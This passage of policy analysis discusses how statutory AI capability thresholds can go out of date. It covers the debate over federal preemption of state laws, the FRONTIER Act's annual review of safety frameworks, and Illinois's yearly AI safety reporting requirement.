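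Laws are slow to correct. A capability threshold that seemed sensible in 2026 could be far too high or too low by 2028, and companies might keep optimising for a test that experts no longer trusted. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was objecting to a three-year block on state laws, but his point applies equally to numbers written into a statute. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned at the same event that inconsistent state rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses. His objection would be strong if several states fixed different audit criteria now.

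Legislators can avoid much of this problem by writing into law only the criteria that don't depend on knowing what level of capability is dangerous. They could require a complete list of running models, a right to interview staff and run live tests, and a public statement of any access the company refused. A public body could set the thresholds and revise them more often. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

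Illinois has a slower way to correct its act. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, its emergency management agency must report on AI safety and recommend any changes to the act. For the first report, the agency will have at most one year of audits to draw on, and it may have only the redacted versions.
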